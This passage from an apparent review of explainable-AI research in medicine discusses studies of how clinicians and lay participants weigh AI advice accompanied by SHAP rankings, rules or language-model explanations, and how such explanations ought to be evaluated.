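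The system's mistakes came from wrong thresholds. For instance, it took account of the temperature only above 31 °C, when the correct threshold was 26 °C. Only someone who knows the correct threshold can spot the mistake in a rule that includes the number 31. The lay participants had to work it out from 18 rounds of feedback, whereas an expert might recognise a wrong threshold immediately. Experts could therefore gain more from rules than these participants did, though an experiment with lay participants can't confirm this.

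The researchers had also written the explanations themselves, with one decisive factor for each decision. Real networks often make overdetermined decisions, where no single factor is decisive.

### Whether doctors follow explained advice

Doctors have their own opinion of a patient, so an explanation may influence them less than it would a lay person. *Quantifying the impact* tested this with 86 intensive-care doctors, who each prescribed doses of two drugs in 16 cases on a computer.

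*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* compares four conditions: no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by an AI system, and an AI-suggested dose with a simple display of feature importance. Every doctor experienced all four conditions, with different patients in each.

The AI's suggestions strongly influenced the doses doctors prescribed, and adding feature importance did not strengthen that influence. The doctors' reports of how useful they found the explanations did not correlate with how much the explanations had changed their prescriptions. Lay participants in the insulin experiments had misjudged their understanding in a similar way, so professional training does not seem to solve the problem.

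*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* measured influence more precisely. Thirty-two physicians, 21 of them residents, each estimated the chance of survival for 59 patients. They gave one estimate before seeing the system's advice and another afterwards, and they saw an explanation for about half of the patients. The outcome was the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

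The median weight of advice was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, so the physicians typically moved about a third of the way towards the advice in either case. For example, a physician who starts at 60 per cent and receives advice of 80 per cent would move to 67 per cent with a weight of 0.35 (7 / 20), and to 66.2 per cent with a weight of 0.31.

The explanations may still have been useful in both cases. An explanation could lead a doctor to follow good advice more closely and bad advice less closely, and the two changes would cancel out in an average. This wouldn't show up in weight of advice, because the formula does not include the right answer.

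### What clinicians say about ranked factors

Clinicians tend to be more enthusiastic when researchers ask for their opinion. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* asked cardiovascular professionals about SHAP explanations, which showed the factors as coloured bars. Participants strongly supported SHAP, and many liked its layout. One said that the colours and bars gave "a fast, well-rounded picture". Some found the axes unclear at first, and one did not know what a SHAP value was, but a short explanation was usually enough.

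Another clinician approved of a ranking because it put NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart, first, saying "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". It is reasonable to check a ranking against experience, and a strange factor at the top would be a warning. But a familiar ranking can also accompany a wrong prediction, as it did for the patient whom the UK regulator's example network wrongly put at high risk. A clinician who relies mainly on agreement will be least suspicious when the network makes a mistake the clinician would also have made.

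The participants disagreed about whether the display was complete and detailed enough. Some asked for normal ranges to compare with the patient's measurements. This is sensible because the length of a SHAP bar shows how much a measurement moved the score relative to the model's baseline, which need not be a healthy value. A reading could be far outside the normal range and still have a short bar.

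Smaller surveys report similarly favorable ratings, but their evidence is weaker. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians from one institution rated SHAP explanations of a model for patients who had had weight-loss surgery. Their average ratings on seven questions ranged from 3.60 to 4.60, apparently out of 5, and were highest for how well the ranking fitted clinical experience. With only five clinicians, one person's change from 4 to 5 moves an average by 0.2. The paper warns against treating the ratings as evidence of clinical benefit and says the rankings could change with a different sample of patients.

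### Rankings put into words

Some differences between explanations may have little to do with their content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, which measures how much the output changes when a single input is removed. The participants were members of the public, who represented patients, and medical students, who represented healthcare staff. The researchers presented each method as text or as a chart.

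Participants trusted Occlusion-1 more than SHAP and felt that they understood it better, but the researchers conclude that people's preference for text probably explains this trend. When they took the format into account, the only remaining difference was that Occlusion-1 as text did better than SHAP as a chart. If the content had been responsible, Occlusion-1 should also have done better when both methods appeared in the same format.

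The content of an explanation still matters to a doctor. In case A, removing one finding at a time gives no finding any credit for the referral, while Shapley values rank finding a first. A participant's preference for the text version does not show which of these answers is more useful.

Language models can now write such text automatically. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes a system that detects abnormal heartbeats, calculates SHAP values and uses a language model to turn them into a report. Twelve cardiologists read reports on normal and abnormal beats and said whether they agreed with five statements. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction. Eleven also found the explanation of the normal beat plausible, and ten found the explanation of the abnormal beat clear. Nine would be comfortable using the system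 as a diagnostic aid, so at least two trusted the prediction more but were not ready to use the system this way.

The paper calls these results a strong validation of its approach, although a note to the same results describes the survey as formative, not clinical validation. The cardiologists did not rate a bare prediction or a SHAP chart for comparison, so the survey can't show what the wording added. The wording also creates a new risk, because a language model could use general cardiology knowledge to supply a medical reason that played no part in the network's calculation. Cardiologists who judge a report by its plausibility would have no way to notice this.

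An experiment with a control group can measure more than experts' approval. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 physicians to four groups for a radiology task. One group of 24 worked without help. The others received a language model's advice as a standard answer (24), a list of possible diagnoses (30) or step-by-step reasoning (23).

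Comparing the physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning with those who worked alone measures the combined effect of the advice and its explanation. Isolating the effect of the explanation requires comparing them with physicians who received the standard answer. The explanations were also text the language model generated to justify its answer, not a ranking calculated from another network, so even a large gain in accuracy would not show that ranked factors help.

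### Catching wrong advice

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues describe the theory that explaining advice to intensive care physicians gives them context that should help them reject unsafe suggestions. Testing this theory requires deliberately giving physicians some advice that the researchers know is bad.

It is difficult to decide which recommendation is correct when several treatments are reasonable. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, five specialists in psychiatric drugs scored the possible antidepressants for each fictional patient. The highest-scoring drug was the correct recommendation, and the lowest-scoring drug was the incorrect one. Clinicians then saw correct, incorrect or no recommendations, combined with different explanations. This gives a clear standard, but the lowest-scoring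 drug may be easier to reject than a plausible second choice, and recommending a second choice is probably the more common mistake in practice.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that correct advice helped physicians who do not specialise in reading X-rays. Each participant received advice on eight X-rays, four of which had arrows pointing to the area that had determined the diagnosis. An arrow may help a non-specialist see a real abnormality. If the advice is wrong, the same arrow could direct attention to a harmless shadow and away from the disease. The benefit from correct advice does not show how often this happens.

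In the insulin experiments, lay participants received wrong advice in a third of the cases and did not make significantly more correct decisions with explanations than without. They at least knew that the system made mistakes, although on average they put its accuracy at about 75 per cent when it was 67. A doctor using a new system may have had no feedback. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), who studied how sonographers respond to a model's predictions, still describe the role of explanations in improving clinical decisions as poorly understood.

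### Comparing rules with ranked factors

None of these experiments compares maximally general rules with ranked factors. The closest is *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, in which ten clinicians evaluated three ways of explaining predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to go to hospital: SHAP, a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables with probabilities attached) and AraucanaXAI, which fits a small decision tree around one case. A doctor can read a path through such a tree as a rule, but the rule may have exceptions or unnecessary conditions. The study collected the clinicians' perceptions and preferences, so it compares how well they accepted the explanations and felt they understood them, not how good their decisions were. Its more detailed findings came from only two of the clinicians, who had volunteered to think aloud.

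The result of a direct comparison would depend heavily on the questions asked. Suppose one group of doctors sees the referral unit's attributions for case A and another sees all four of the unit's maximally general rules.

| Question | Attributions (a 5, b 3, c 2, d 1) | Four rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which finding raised the score most? | a | the rules do not contain the answer |
| Did b raise the score more than d? | yes | the rules do not contain the answer |
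| Would the unit still refer this patient without a? | only a doctor who knows the threshold can tell | yes, because b, c and d are enough |
| Would it refer a patient with only a and d? | only a doctor who knows the threshold can tell | yes |

Researchers will find that rankings work better if they ask only about the score, but will favour rules if they ask only about decisions. Doctors who see the attributions could answer all four questions by adding up the numbers if they were also given the threshold, but only because this unit has no hidden units. In the insulin experiments, two such measures gave different results, since the same rules helped people name a factor but did not help them predict the advice.

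A fair test would also need to include the network's wrong decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review, recommends comparing a prediction alone, a prediction with an explanation, and a prediction with both an explanation and its uncertainty, while recording when clinicians override the system. Wrong predictions would be especially informative for testing maximally general rules, because a verifier can prove such a rule even when the network is mistaken. The proof covers only what the network will decide. If doctors question a diagnosis less after reading that a rule is proven, the most rigorous explanations could make errors harder to catch than less rigorous ones would.
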